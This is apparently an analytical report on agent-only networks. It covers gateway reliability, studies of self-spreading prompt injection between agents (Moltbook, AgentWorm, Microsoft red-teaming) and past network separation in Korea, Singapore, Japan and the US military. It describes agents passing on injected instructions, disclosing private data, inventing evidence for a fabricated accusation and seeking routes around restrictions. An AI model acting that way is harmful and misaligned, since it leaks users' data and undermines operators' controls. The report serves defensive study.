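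A central gateway can also save tool developers work. MCP went through four versions in 13 months, according to Li and colleagues, and Alibaba's gateway translates between versions so that each tool's developer doesn't have to. But CNCF points out that a proxy is another component to secure and monitor.

### Reliability

A gateway that every request must cross can stop all the work behind it. Suppose the gateway and the laboratory's ordering service each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The chance that both are working is:

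*0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001*

The agent can therefore place orders about 99.8% of the time. The time when it can't doubles from about 9 hours a year to 17.5. If the gateway also depends on a database that works 99.9% of the time, availability falls to 99.7%. Alibaba's engineers had this kind of dependence on a shared session store, which they describe as a bottleneck and a reliability risk.

Independent failure is an assumption, and real failures often overlap. If the gateway and the service always failed together, because of a power cut for example, both would still be available 99.9% of the time. But overlap makes a backup gateway less useful to the hospital. Two gateways that failed independently would both be down for only about 30 seconds a year, but a mistaken rule copied to both would stop them at the same time.

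The hospital also has to decide what happens when the policy check fails. By default, Shaw's system lets the call proceed and raises an alert, even if the operator has set it to enforce the policy. This keeps the agent working but removes the protection, even if an attacker caused the failure. For laboratory orders, refusing the call and having staff order urgent tests by telephone would be safer. Searches of stored drug guidance could continue because they send nothing outside the hospital.

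## Do agents on a shared network endanger one another?

A network that separates agents from people can bring the agents into closer contact with each other, and harmful instructions can spread between them. In small experiments, a single message has spread from agent to agent through an entire group without further help from the attacker. Researchers looked for a large outbreak on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and did not find one. How far an instruction spreads depends on how many others each agent contacts, how readily those agents accept it and how soon someone intervenes.

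### Why agents are vulnerable to each other

Prompt injection can also come from other agents. On an agent-only network, other agents write much of what an agent reads, and the agent should act on some of it. If a hospital had one agent for records and another for laboratory orders, the laboratory agent would have to act on requests from the records agent, and a false request could look exactly like a real one.

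Many of the agents may also run the same model, in which case a fraudulent email that fools one is likely to fool the others. Human employees may each react to the same email differently.

Agents can also act before people have time to respond. Suppose each agent that receives an instruction passes it to two new agents five minutes later. The instruction would reach 127 agents in half an hour, which is how long OpenAI allows its staff to rule out a severe alarm. If agents checked their messages only every four hours, reaching that many would take a day.

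### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents could post and people could only watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that over 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posts discussed machine consciousness or declared hostility to humanity, and these drew worldwide press coverage.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that within minutes the security firm found a key that let anyone read and change Moltbook's entire database. Fortune (2026) reported that this exposed thousands of private messages, over 35,000 email addresses and the access keys of 1.5 million agents. Only about 17,000 people owned those agents, and people could post while posing as agents.

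Li used timing to estimate how much of the activity was autonomous. Moltbook's agents typically woke on a schedule, every four hours or more, so regular gaps between posts suggested that the agent was posting autonomously. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had regular timing, 54.8% had the irregular timing that Li attributes to human influence, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is an imperfect guide because a technical fault can also make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and a person can write the posts that an agent publishes on schedule.

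Attempted manipulation was common. Li cites a finding by Simula Research Laboratory that 2.6% of the site's content contained prompt injections, so an agent that read 50 posts at random would have a 73% chance of encountering at least one. Most of these attempts may have failed. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined activity on Moltbook and found several attempts to start self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

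The security breach forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and its operators reset every agent's key. In February they added a puzzle meant to keep people out, although a person could get an AI to solve it. Meta bought the site in March, and it is still running. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

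#### Weak evidence about a restricted network

Moltbook's problems with impersonation and spam are poor evidence of what would happen on a restricted network. Moltbook's founder said he had an AI assistant write all of the site's code, and at first the site did not verify that its users were AI agents or limit how many agents one person could register. A restricted network could check each agent and its owner, limit how often agents post and protect its database.

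The lack of a large outbreak isn't very reassuring either. Li found that 93.8% of comments were direct replies to posts, so there were few long exchanges in which an instruction could pass from agent to agent. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents were also more suspicious of messages when told they were on a social network. Agents that work for the same company would have better reason to trust each other and would often have to act on what they read.

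### Experiments with spreading instructions

*Prompt Infection* (2024), an early study of injected instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next, found that they worked better than non-copying instructions in most of the scenarios tested. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) adds that self-copying instructions spread faster when all the agents shared a message history. The spread was slow at first, then rapid, and levelled off as fewer unaffected agents remained. Labelling each message with its origin significantly reduced the spread when combined with other defences.

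Later studies used newer models and more realistic software. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw agents, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) compared three software frameworks for running agents. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a closed internal platform where more than 100 agents exchanged messages, traded and voted on each other's posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied small teams and longer chains of agents.

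| Study | Agents and connections | Spread measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | An affected agent paired with a new one, 2,250 times across five models | 63% of trials succeeded (40–84% by model) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 90 chains of up to five hops | 3.0 to 4.8 hops on average, by route |
| *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* | Chains within each of three frameworks and across frameworks | Three hops in every case |
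| Microsoft Research | A test group of six agents, each choosing whom to message next | All six agents |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | A team of six, with the first agent linked to all the others | Benign ideas spread with most models, harmful ones with some |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | A team of six, with the first agent linked to only one other | Much less spread |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Agents meeting in pairs, in a chain | About half of meetings after the first, for instructions selected to spread well |

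Microsoft's platform is the closest of these to a restricted agent-only network. It limited agents to one post every 30 minutes and restricted their use of tools, but each of the six agents still disclosed private data and passed the message on. The message circulated for over twelve minutes and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

The success rates were high partly because the conditions favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to three attempts per trial, which raised success against the most resistant model from 22% to 40%. Their test network also carried little other traffic. They expect instructions to spread more slowly on real channels, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice something odd.

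#### What slowed the spread

In the chains of agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, instructions sent as plain text often changed as agents reworded them, and they succeeded at 74% of hops from one agent to the next. Instructions carried by a shared software add-on, which did not change, succeeded at 96%. Operators of a closed network should therefore inspect the add-ons its agents share as well as their messages.

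Studies disagree about how effective written warnings are. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded affected ones to remove the self-spreading instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that their strictest warning cut the attack success rate only from 65% to 37%. The two teams used different attacks and mostly different models, so a warning is worth adding, but an operator shouldn't depend on it.

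OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that, when a session ends, discards any changes the agent made to its own standing instructions. With the sandbox on, none of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues succeeded. Restricting the commands that agents could run was less effective because it stopped the harmful action but didn't stop affected agents from passing on the malicious instruction. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could analyse had the sandbox switched on.

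### The spread threshold

Epidemiologists use the letter *R* for the average number of people that each infected person infects. The same measure works for agents. If an affected agent contacts *c* others and each contact has a probability *p* of passing on the instruction, then:

*R = c × p*

With 20 contacts and a 10% chance per contact, *R* is 2, so on average the number of newly affected agents doubles at each step. Limiting each agent to 8 contacts reduces *R* to 0.8, so on average each step affects fewer agents than the last. An outbreak that started with one agent would then affect an average of five agents, including the first. Spread tends to grow when *R* exceeds 1, but even with an *R* of 2, about 18% of outbreaks that started with one agent would die out by chance.

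The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The contacts cover the whole time an agent is affected.** If the limit is 8 contacts a day and nobody resets the agent for three days, it makes 24 contacts and *R* is 2.4.
- **Each contact reaches an unaffected agent.** In a small group, agents soon start contacting others that already have the instruction, so growth slows.
- **Every contact carries the same independent risk.** In practice, the risk varies with the model, the task and how far the message has changed.
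- **Agents have similar numbers of contacts.** A coordinating agent that messages 500 others would affect about 50 of them, even if most agents contact only a few.

A shared page can work like a coordinating agent, because one post reaches every agent that reads it. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board worked this way. Limiting direct messages would not control how far such posts spread, so an operator also needs to limit how many agents can read each shared page.

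In Microsoft's test, each agent forwarded the message to one other, so *R* was about 1. The message kept circulating, but the number of agents forwarding it at each step did not grow. The loop still used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners had to pay for.

Zhang and colleagues projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents from their measured success rates. With five contacts per agent in each cycle, *R* would range from 2.0 to 4.2 depending on the model. Even if operators cleaned half of the affected agents every cycle, 37% to 58% of all agents would remain affected. With one contact per agent and the same cleaning, the outbreak would die out at the average success rate. These projections probably overstate the danger to a real network, because they assume that every agent is as exposed as those in the laboratory. But they show that frequent cleaning works much better when agents have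 few contacts.

### One model or several?

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that susceptibility to their messages varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so greater ability evidently doesn't guarantee resistance. These models all have successors, so the ranking may have changed.

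An operator might therefore put every agent on the most resistant model. That should stop the attacks researchers have already tested, but one new attack that defeated the model could affect the whole network. Suppose each model has a 5% chance a year of encountering such an attack. If all agents use one model, the operator has a 5% chance of losing the whole network. If half use a second model with an independent 5% chance, the chance of losing the whole network falls to 0.25%, but the chance of losing at least half of it rises to 9.75%.

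A mixture of models can also reduce *R*. If half of an agent's 20 contacts run a model that is immune to the message, only ten can accept it, and *R* falls from 2 to 1. This works less well if one attack succeeds against many models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the add-on route succeeded in 53% to 91% of trials with each of the five models. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, attacks also spread across frameworks, which suggests that varying the surrounding software is not enough.

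For a hospital, using a different model for the gateway's judge seems more useful than varying the agents' models. If the agents and the judge share a weakness, a message that deceives an agent may also get past the judge. Using a second model makes a shared mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Can a separate network make outbreaks easier to stop?

Agents on the open internet can also affect one another, through email, forums and shared documents. Supporters of a separate network can reply that it at least lets one operator see the traffic and stop it. Microsoft's tests support the case for seeing the traffic. In one test, an attacker asked an agent to collect private information from a second agent. The first agent wrote its own friendly request, so the second saw no sign of the attacker when it disclosed the information. Only a record of messages across the network could link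 the attacker to the disclosure. On the open internet, parts of that record might belong to several companies.

An operator can also limit the spread of a harmful message before anyone has identified it. Microsoft Research recommends limits on how far and how often messages travel, along with quarantine for suspected outbreaks. Even Moltbook's operators had some success with central control. After they intervened, the share of the site's comments produced by four accounts fell from 32% to 0.5%.

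Shutting the network immediately stops new contacts over it, but affected agents can start spreading a harmful instruction again when the network reopens. Zhang and colleagues restarted affected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the harmful instruction was still there every time. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once an outbreak is large, the operator may have to reset most of the affected agents at once, or those not yet reset will affect the others again. The operator therefore needs clean copies of the agents' standing instructions and memory, but restoring a copy from last week also erases whatever an agent has legitimately learned since.

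Shutting down the network also interrupts useful work, so an operator may hesitate to do it. Dividing the network into segments makes the decision easier, because the operator can close the affected segment and leave the others running. However, the gateways between segments must inspect messages between agents as well as requests to databases and outside services. As with agent channels, closing the network doesn't stop an agent that can connect another way.

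Agents may provide some of the defence themselves. On Microsoft's platform, one agent's statement about privacy became a top post, and other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had previously worked. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month and found that they adopted their communities' norms and enforced them on others. But false beliefs can spread in the same way, and an operator can't count on the useful norm spreading first. In another Microsoft test, a fabricated accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence to support it.

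On balance, the supporters' reply is convincing for a network whose operator records messages, limits contacts and can restore clean agents. Without those measures, a separate network may just let a harmful instruction spread to more agents. The safest starting point is to separate agents from each other as well as from the outside world. The hospital agent, for example, doesn't need to exchange messages with other hospitals' agents. If the operator allows only the connections that a task requires, many agents will have no direct contact with one another. An agent market can't avoid the risk this way, because its agents have to negotiate with strangers.

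## What did earlier separate networks achieve?

Governments and banks have kept people's work computers on separate networks for many years, and their experience is the best available evidence of how well a separate network for agents might work. In South Korea, Singapore, Japan and the US military, separation made it harder for intruders to reach the most sensitive systems or take data out, but it also got in the way of ordinary work. Many of the later losses involved data that staff had kept outside the separate network, or people who had permission to use it.

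### South Korea's financial firms

In 2013, a cyberattack paralysed the computers of several South Korean banks and broadcasters. The Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's financial regulator, then required financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. The Korea Times (2024) reports that the rule has applied since September of that year. Firms had to separate their data centres physically. Other offices could use software instead, so an employee might have the internal network and the internet in two windows on one screen.

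The rule became more of a burden as software moved online. Firms increasingly wanted to rent programs over the internet, and most generative AI services were available only that way. In its August 2024 roadmap, the FSC acknowledged that separation caused inefficiency and obstructed research, and it began to allow exceptions:

- **August 2024.** Firms could apply to use generative AI through a "regulatory sandbox", a legal scheme that suspends a rule for approved trials. They had to put security measures in place first, and the authorities would inspect them.
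- **April 2026.** Firms no longer needed individual approval to use cloud software for office work, as the FSC's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) explains. The exemption excludes personal identification and credit data. The Financial Security Institute has to screen each program, and firms must review their own compliance every six months.
- **May 2026.** Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model led to a one-year exemption for firms that wanted to use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. The FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026) limited it to 49 firms with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff. Participants had to report what they learned to the government.
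- **September 2026.** The FSC's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026) announced a second round with 15 places. It lowered the thresholds to 2 trillion won and 300 staff and admitted large electronic payment firms, so 75 firms qualified.

*금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대* (도, 2026) reports that in the first round, AI models examined millions of lines of code within hours, regardless of how skilled the firm's own security staff were. A lawmaker told the National Assembly that only 20 of the 49 eligible firms had applied. *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진* (도, 2026) reports that firms were reluctant to pay for a new security system under an exemption that lasted one year and had no provision for renewal. The network separation rule was meant to stop attackers, but it also blocked tools for defending against them, and the short exemption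 did little to change that.

#### The attacks of autumn 2026

A data breach at Shinhan Bank came to light on 30 September. Two weeks later, regulators counted 16 financial firms hit by attacks that they suspected AI agents had carried out. The attacks exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). By early November, the authorities had received reports of 40 security incidents at 37 firms (Park, 2026, *Fighting AI with AI*). The incidents exposed over 473,000 records, and thieves took at least 1 billion won (under $1 million).

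The FSC postponed the second round of exemptions. Two banks from the first round were among the victims. Shinhan lost data on about 25,000 customers and Hana on 89 (박 and 조, 2026, *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절*). This is weak evidence that the exemptions caused the breaches. The first round had only ten places, so at least six of the 16 firms hit by mid-October had no exemption. A senior official also said the separation rule had little direct connection with the leaks.

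이 (2026) reported in *'빗장 풀려다 해킹 폭탄'···금융 망분리 완화 왜 멈춰 섰나* that the breaches were concentrated in loan and office-support systems with outside connections and did not involve the core financial networks. As of mid-October, regulators had found no sign that account or card numbers had leaked. Separation probably protected the core, as its supporters argue, although nobody knows how far the same attackers would have got without it. The intruders still obtained names, contact details and resident registration numbers, because firms kept copies of them in the exposed systems. To protect customers' data, a firm has to trace the paths from every copy, including those outside the main database.

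Many of the remaining weaknesses had little to do with the separation rule. Inspectors found deficiencies at 130 of 555 firms, including missing security updates and no round-the-clock monitoring. AI might help firms find such problems sooner, but firms could have fixed many of them with ordinary maintenance.

#### Where the rule stands

On 5 November, FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon announced that the regulator would phase the rule out. A task force is to produce a plan by the end of March 2027. According to *걸어잠갔던 '금융권 망(網)' 전면 풀린다* (손, 2026), the task force will consider how to protect data based on its importance, how to apply zero trust, and what executives should be accountable for. The FSC also intends to make the temporary exemptions for security tools permanent.

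On 1 December, the FSC described a more cautious version that would lift the rule for firms with advanced security, as 도 (2026) reported in *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질*. The 2013 rule therefore remains in force for now, with a growing list of exceptions. Hwang Suk-jin, a security professor at Dongguk University, told Park that regulators should keep separation and vary its strictness with the importance of the systems and data. The attacks support that advice, because they breached poorly maintained systems outside the core networks but apparently not the core networks themselves.

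The FSC is also preparing for agents that act for customers. A trial is due to begin in January 2027 with transfers between a customer's own accounts (김, 2026, *'AI가 대신 이체' 내년 1월 실증…금융위, '지급지시업' 신설 추진*). This is a sensible place to start because a mistaken transfer would leave the money with its owner. The regulator will widen the trial as results come in.

### South Korea's government

South Korean ministries began separating their networks in the late 2000s, before the banks did. In 2016, intruders whom the government linked to North Korea nevertheless stole military documents, including war plans, from the defence ministry's internal network. Investigators found that this network, though officially separate, had a link to the internet, so it would have failed the deletion test.

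In October 2025, the National Intelligence Service disclosed a later case in which intruders with stolen staff credentials had access to the government's shared document system for almost three years. They came in through the intended entrance rather than a stray connection. The entrance worked as designed, but it could not distinguish the intruders from the employees whose credentials they were using.

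Since 2024, the Service has been replacing uniform separation with three grades of system: classified, sensitive and open. Ministries can use cloud services and generative AI more freely in the open grade, while classified systems keep the strictest controls. Hwang recommends a similar approach for banks.

### Singapore's public service and hospitals

In 2016, Singapore's government announced that it would cut about 100,000 public service computers off from the internet, mainly to prevent leaks from emails and shared documents. It did so the following year. Public servants could still browse the web on separate devices, so they lost time and convenience more than access to information.

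Public hospitals took a different course because staff had told IHiS, the agency that ran the hospitals' computer systems, that they needed the internet for daily work. IHiS chose a remote browser, which shows a web page on the work computer while another machine connects to the internet. Technical problems delayed it until 2019, according to Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018).

SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public healthcare institutions, still had computers connected to the internet in mid-2018, when attackers took the personal details of 1.5 million patients and records of the prime minister's medicines. The blog barnoldlaw (2019) reproduces the official inquiry's account of the response. IHiS and the national cybersecurity agency began joint work on 10 July, but they saw more malicious activity on 19 July. SingHealth's computers were disconnected from the internet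 the next day, and nobody detected any suspicious activity after that.

The timing suggests that separation helped, but IHiS also blocked the attackers' suspected control servers, reloaded its own servers with clean software and disabled a tool the attackers had used, according to the Ministry of Health's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack on Singhealth’s IT System*. The result therefore can't be attributed to separation alone.

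The stronger argument is that separation would have cut both the route the intruders used to control their software from outside and the one they used to send the data out over the internet. Teo Chee Hean, then deputy prime minister, said days after the announcement that the hospitals could and should have had separation, and that it would have disrupted the attack.

The inquiry made sixteen recommendations, according to SCL's *Singapore's worst cyber attack* (2019). In one, it asked the health sector to reconsider its internet access and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of full separation and of isolated browsing. Others dealt with training, administrators' accounts and incident response. *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack*, from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, reports that the inquiry found shortcomings among staff, as well as in the systems, had contributed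 to the failure to stop the attack or limit its impact. One senior manager had not raised the alarm because he didn't want more work. Cutting the connection would have helped even with that manager in place, because it doesn't depend on staff raising the alarm.

The Ministry of Health initially described the separation as temporary, though it might become permanent in some areas. Even after the country's worst breach, the ministry was looking for a way to give hospital staff web access again. In January 2019, it returned to the earlier idea and planned to try a virtual browser at one hospital group.

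### Japan's local governments

Japan adopted its layered networks after a leak at the Japan Pension Service in 2015. The main pension database was on a protected system, but staff had copied data from it to shared folders that computers with internet access could reach. Intruders got in through malicious emails and took about 1.25 million records.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications then asked local governments to divide their systems into three layers. The innermost holds tax, welfare and other records tied to residents' national identity numbers. The middle layer carries staff documents and connects to a closed network between governments. The outer layer provides web browsing and outside email. Software removes potentially dangerous content from internet files before they enter the middle layer. Each prefecture also runs a shared, monitored internet connection, so small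 towns don't have to monitor their own.

Of the four cases, this is the closest to an agent network with several enclaves. Its drawbacks were practical: staff had to move files between layers and sometimes switch machines. Cloud software, video meetings and working from home were awkward because the tools were on the internet and the documents were kept off it. In 2020, the ministry offered a second model that moves most staff computers to the internet layer if the local government adds stronger protection to each machine. In 2024, it added a compromise that keeps computers in the middle layer but lets them connect directly to approved cloud services. Like the FSC, the ministry found that it had to allow controlled connections to useful services.

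Separation also didn't stop people from carrying data out. In June 2022, a contractor's employee took a memory stick with data on all of Amagasaki's roughly 460,000 residents to use at another site, then lost the bag holding it after an evening of drinking. Police helped find the bag two days later, and no leak was found. The three layers couldn't protect the data once it was on the stick, so a local government also needs rules on who may copy records and how many they may copy at once.

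### The US military's classified networks

The US military keeps separate networks for different levels of secrecy. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and connects to the internet through controlled points. SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret, and JWICS carries top secret intelligence. Someone who works at all three levels may need three computers, or equipment that switches between networks, and the rules allow data to move between levels only through approved transfers. The military accepts this expense because a leak could lead to deaths.

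In 2008, malicious software spread through classified and unclassified US military systems. In a 2010 Foreign Affairs essay, *Defending a New Domain*, deputy defence secretary William Lynn described it as the most serious breach of military computers up to that time. A foreign intelligence agency had put the software on a removable drive, so it could get in without an internet connection. The military banned removable drives for over a year, which disrupted units that relied on them to move maps and reports. The clean-up took nearly fourteen months, according to Wired.

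The infection shows that malware can get into a separate network. Separation still helps, because malware on a network with no internet connection has more trouble receiving new instructions and sending out what it finds. It would be a mistake to leave the inside unmonitored on the assumption that nothing hostile can get in.

Two years later, Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst with authorised access to SIPRNet, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables that users of the network could read. After the attacks of September 2001, the government had shared more information among agencies so that analysts could connect scattered clues, which also allowed one analyst to copy a great deal. In response to the leak, the State Department temporarily disconnected its cable database from SIPRNet. Hundreds of thousands of people could use the network,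 so having access was little indication that a person needed a particular document.

### Zero trust

The main objection to relying on a network boundary comes from zero trust. The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as SP 800-207. It rejects the assumption that a user or machine deserves trust because of its network location or because the organisation owns it. Under zero trust, permission to use one resource does not include permission to use others.

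In NIST's model, an access request goes through these steps:

1. An enforcement point, which is a kind of gateway, intercepts the request before it reaches the resource.
2. A policy engine decides whether to allow it, using the requester's identity, the state of its machine, the sensitivity of the resource and other evidence, such as unusual behaviour.
3. If the answer is yes, a policy administrator tells the enforcement point to open a connection for that session.
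4. The system keeps monitoring the connection and can close it if the evidence changes.

The breaches in Singapore and at the Pentagon help to explain the appeal. Intruders were inside SingHealth's network for most of a year before they took the patients' data. The network boundary could not slow them down once they had crossed it, but a check at each database might have. At a financial security conference in Seoul in November 2026, Heo Se-kyung of the Financial Security Institute urged firms to stop assuming that anything inside the network can be trusted (이, 2026, *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권…제로트러스트 전환·보안 투자 과제*).

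Zero trust means checking every request rather than trusting those that come from inside a boundary, but an organisation can do this and still keep the boundary. One of NIST's zero trust designs puts gateways around small groups of machines, and NIST expects most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defences for a long time. At the same conference in Seoul, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argued that firms should assume intruders will get in and control the routes to core financial systems. Illumio sells software for dividing networks, so the advice suits its business, but it also fits what happened to the Korean banks. The US Defense Department is combining zero trust with separate networks on a large scale. Under its 2022 strategy, it aims to introduce zero trust across the department by the end of the 2027 fiscal year, and it is keeping its classified networks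 separate from the internet.

Combining boundaries with request checks is useful because they fail in different circumstances. A boundary couldn't stop Manning from opening a cable, but a check on whether an analyst in Iraq needed that cable could have. The check would miss a thief who stole an employee's credentials and imitated that employee's habits, but if the protected system had no route to the internet, the thief would need another way to reach it.

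The combination matters more for agents, because deceiving an agent is easier than stealing its identity. NIST's 2020 document warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker had no permission to do, and that such agents may face weaker identity checks than people. A policy engine might therefore approve a deceived hospital agent's request for a record, but a guarded exit could still keep the record from reaching the attacker.

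### Why agents are different from staff

The earlier networks served people whom an employer had hired and trained, and could discipline. There were also few enough users to check individually. Spending five minutes a year reviewing each of Singapore's 100,000 public service computers would take an administrator about 8,300 hours, or four or five full-time jobs. A company that started 100,000 new agents every day and spent five minutes on each would need over 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Software would have to do almost all the checking, and a mistake in its rules could admit thousands of agents before anyone noticed.

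The systems on those earlier networks also changed slowly. A bank could list its payment servers and expect the list to be mostly right a year later, whereas an agent's needs can change mid-task. South Korea took over a decade to go from its first rule to broad exceptions for cloud software and AI. Someone operating agents would have to make comparable decisions in days, and would be more tempted to approve too much.

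The biggest difference is in how information comes in from the outside world. A Singaporean official can read a web page on one device and write a memo on another, remembering the useful facts without passing on a hidden command. If one agent browsed the web and another worked with the records, they would need a filter between them to do the same. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested one such filter, which reduces messages to fixed fields.

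Even that would be too restrictive for many agents. The earlier networks offer little guidance here because they mostly served people who could do much of their work with internal records.

Agents are easier to confine than people in some respects. They don't carry personal phones or lose bags, and an operator can erase an agent after each task and start again from a clean copy. An operator can also limit an agent to one patient's record for ten minutes, which would frustrate a doctor. Many of the leaks in these four cases began when someone looked for a more convenient way to work, and an agent without permission to copy a file may be unable to take such a shortcut.

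But hundreds of OpenAI's test agents also looked for other ways to work when they met a restriction. The pension staff in Japan and the contractor in Amagasaki were only trying to get a job done. An agent with the same motive can try far more routes in an afternoon than an office full of clerks would in a year, so a boundary that held well enough against staff may not hold as well against agents.

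## Could an agent-only network be built, and who would control admission?

One organisation can build an agent-only network today from products that cloud companies sell. Several organisations could share one if they agreed on whom to admit and who is liable when an agent does damage. A global network would need much more, including identities that work with every service and an admission process that rival companies and governments would accept.

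| Network | What exists | What is missing | Who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one organisation | Private virtual networks, sandboxes, gateways and registers of agents | A known owner for every agent; control over agents that suppliers host | The organisation's departments and its cloud company |
| Shared by approved organisations | Closed networks for banks and governments | Common rules for agents, liability and the withdrawal of access | The members, an operator and probably a regulator |
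| Global | The internet's names, addresses and certificates; signed requests; draft protocols | An agreed form of agent identity, fast withdrawal of access and an accepted way to decide admission | Standards bodies, cloud companies, websites and governments |

### Inside one organisation

Companies are already moving agents onto private virtual networks. Microsoft's *Hosted agents in your own virtual network* (2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose claims agents run with public access switched off and reach their database, files and search index through private connections. A Microsoft employee wrote it after helping several teams in different industries make this move, all of which had the same five questions. The technology is evidently available, but setting it up is still awkward.

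Agent Grid is meant to make such networks easier to control. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Grid* (17 November 2026) describes agents as "untrusted insiders" because they have legitimate access to sensitive systems but someone may redirect them. Agent Grid divides the network into segments and checks each agent's verified identity, its destination and the operation it requests. A company could let an agent read support records while blocking it from using a tool on the same server to delete them.

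These checks run in the network of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, outside the agent's sandbox. Customers don't have to change the agent's code or manage a sidecar for each agent, which the design by Tran and colleagues uses. Microsoft argues that a separate gateway for every kind of connection means too many policies to maintain, while one gateway for everything can become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Building the checks into the network avoids that choice, but customers then depend on Microsoft for the machines, the network and the enforcement of their rules.

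Microsoft's products for agents are at different stages of release. Agent 365, its service for overseeing agents, became generally available in May (Microsoft, 2026). *Notes of the week* (Baeke, 2026) reports that Azure AI Gateway, a controlled route to models and tools, is also generally available. *Azure Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Microsoft, 2026) says the company is making microVM sandboxes, network controls and an identity service for agents available. Agent Grid covers only supported Azure environments and is too new to have a track record. Buyers should treat its protection against prompt injection, in particular, as unproven until someone has tested it against attackers who adapt.

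Customers use these products to control their own agents, so none of them is a network that competing organisations share. Even within one organisation, keeping track of agents is hard. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered over 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, and that they now ask who owns each one. If only 1% had no known owner, that would be 500,000 agents. Registering an agent also doesn't limit what it can reach, so an administrator still has to decide that. Microsoft's identity service offers access that expires after a set time, which limits how long a forgotten agent keeps its permissions.

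### A network shared by approved organisations

The hospital agent needs to use a laboratory that another company owns. Two organisations can agree terms directly, but 100 organisations would need 4,950 agreements to cover every pair. If they all joined a network with a common operator, they would need only 100, one between each organisation and the operator.

Banks have had an arrangement like this for decades. SWIFT, a cooperative that banks own, carries payment messages among more than 11,000 institutions. But membership doesn't guarantee that the messages sent in a member's name are legitimate. In 2016, thieves who had hacked Bangladesh's central bank sent payment orders over SWIFT in the bank's name and stole $81 million. The bank was an approved member, and the orders looked like its own. The laboratory would face the same problem if an approved hospital's agent were deceived.

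A shared network for agents would have to go further than SWIFT. Each member might run thousands of agents and start new ones every hour, so the operator could hardly approve them one by one. It could instead admit organisations and make each one vouch for its own agents, with limits on how many it may run and what they may do. Members would then need to agree on who pays for a false order: the hospital whose agent sent it, the laboratory that accepted it or the supplier of the model.

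Such a network could still let agents look for services outside it. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent search its organisation's private register first and consult outside registers only if its administrator allows it. Each outside search would leave a record. This seems sensible for a hospital, which could then find out when an agent had started looking for an unapproved laboratory.

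### Upgrade the internet or switch to something new?

Raskar and colleagues mainly consider the global case. They ask whether the systems used to find and identify websites could also work for agents, or whether agents need new ones. For websites, the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and certificate authorities issue the digital certificates that sites use to prove they control their names.

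Both suit websites, which seldom move. An agent may run for a few seconds, change machines or create helpers. According to Raskar and colleagues, some users may not see a change in DNS for 24 to 48 hours, and although an authority can issue a certificate in under a minute, withdrawing one quickly everywhere is much harder. They compare two ways forward:

| | Upgrade | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | New kinds of DNS record | A new index that agents can search by ability, such as translation |
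| Identity | Certificates with added details about the agent's software | Identifiers that the agents' owners control, without a central authority |
| Withdrawing trust | About a minute | Milliseconds |
| Governance | Existing internet bodies | A federation of registers |
| Works with today's software | Mostly | Partly, through gateways |
| Estimated time | 12–18 months | 3–5 years |

Raskar and colleagues expect a hybrid, perhaps with central registers for critical agents, decentralised ones for specialised agents and bridges between them. They have a stake in the answer because they belong to Project NANDA, which works on this kind of infrastructure, and propose their own format for describing agents.

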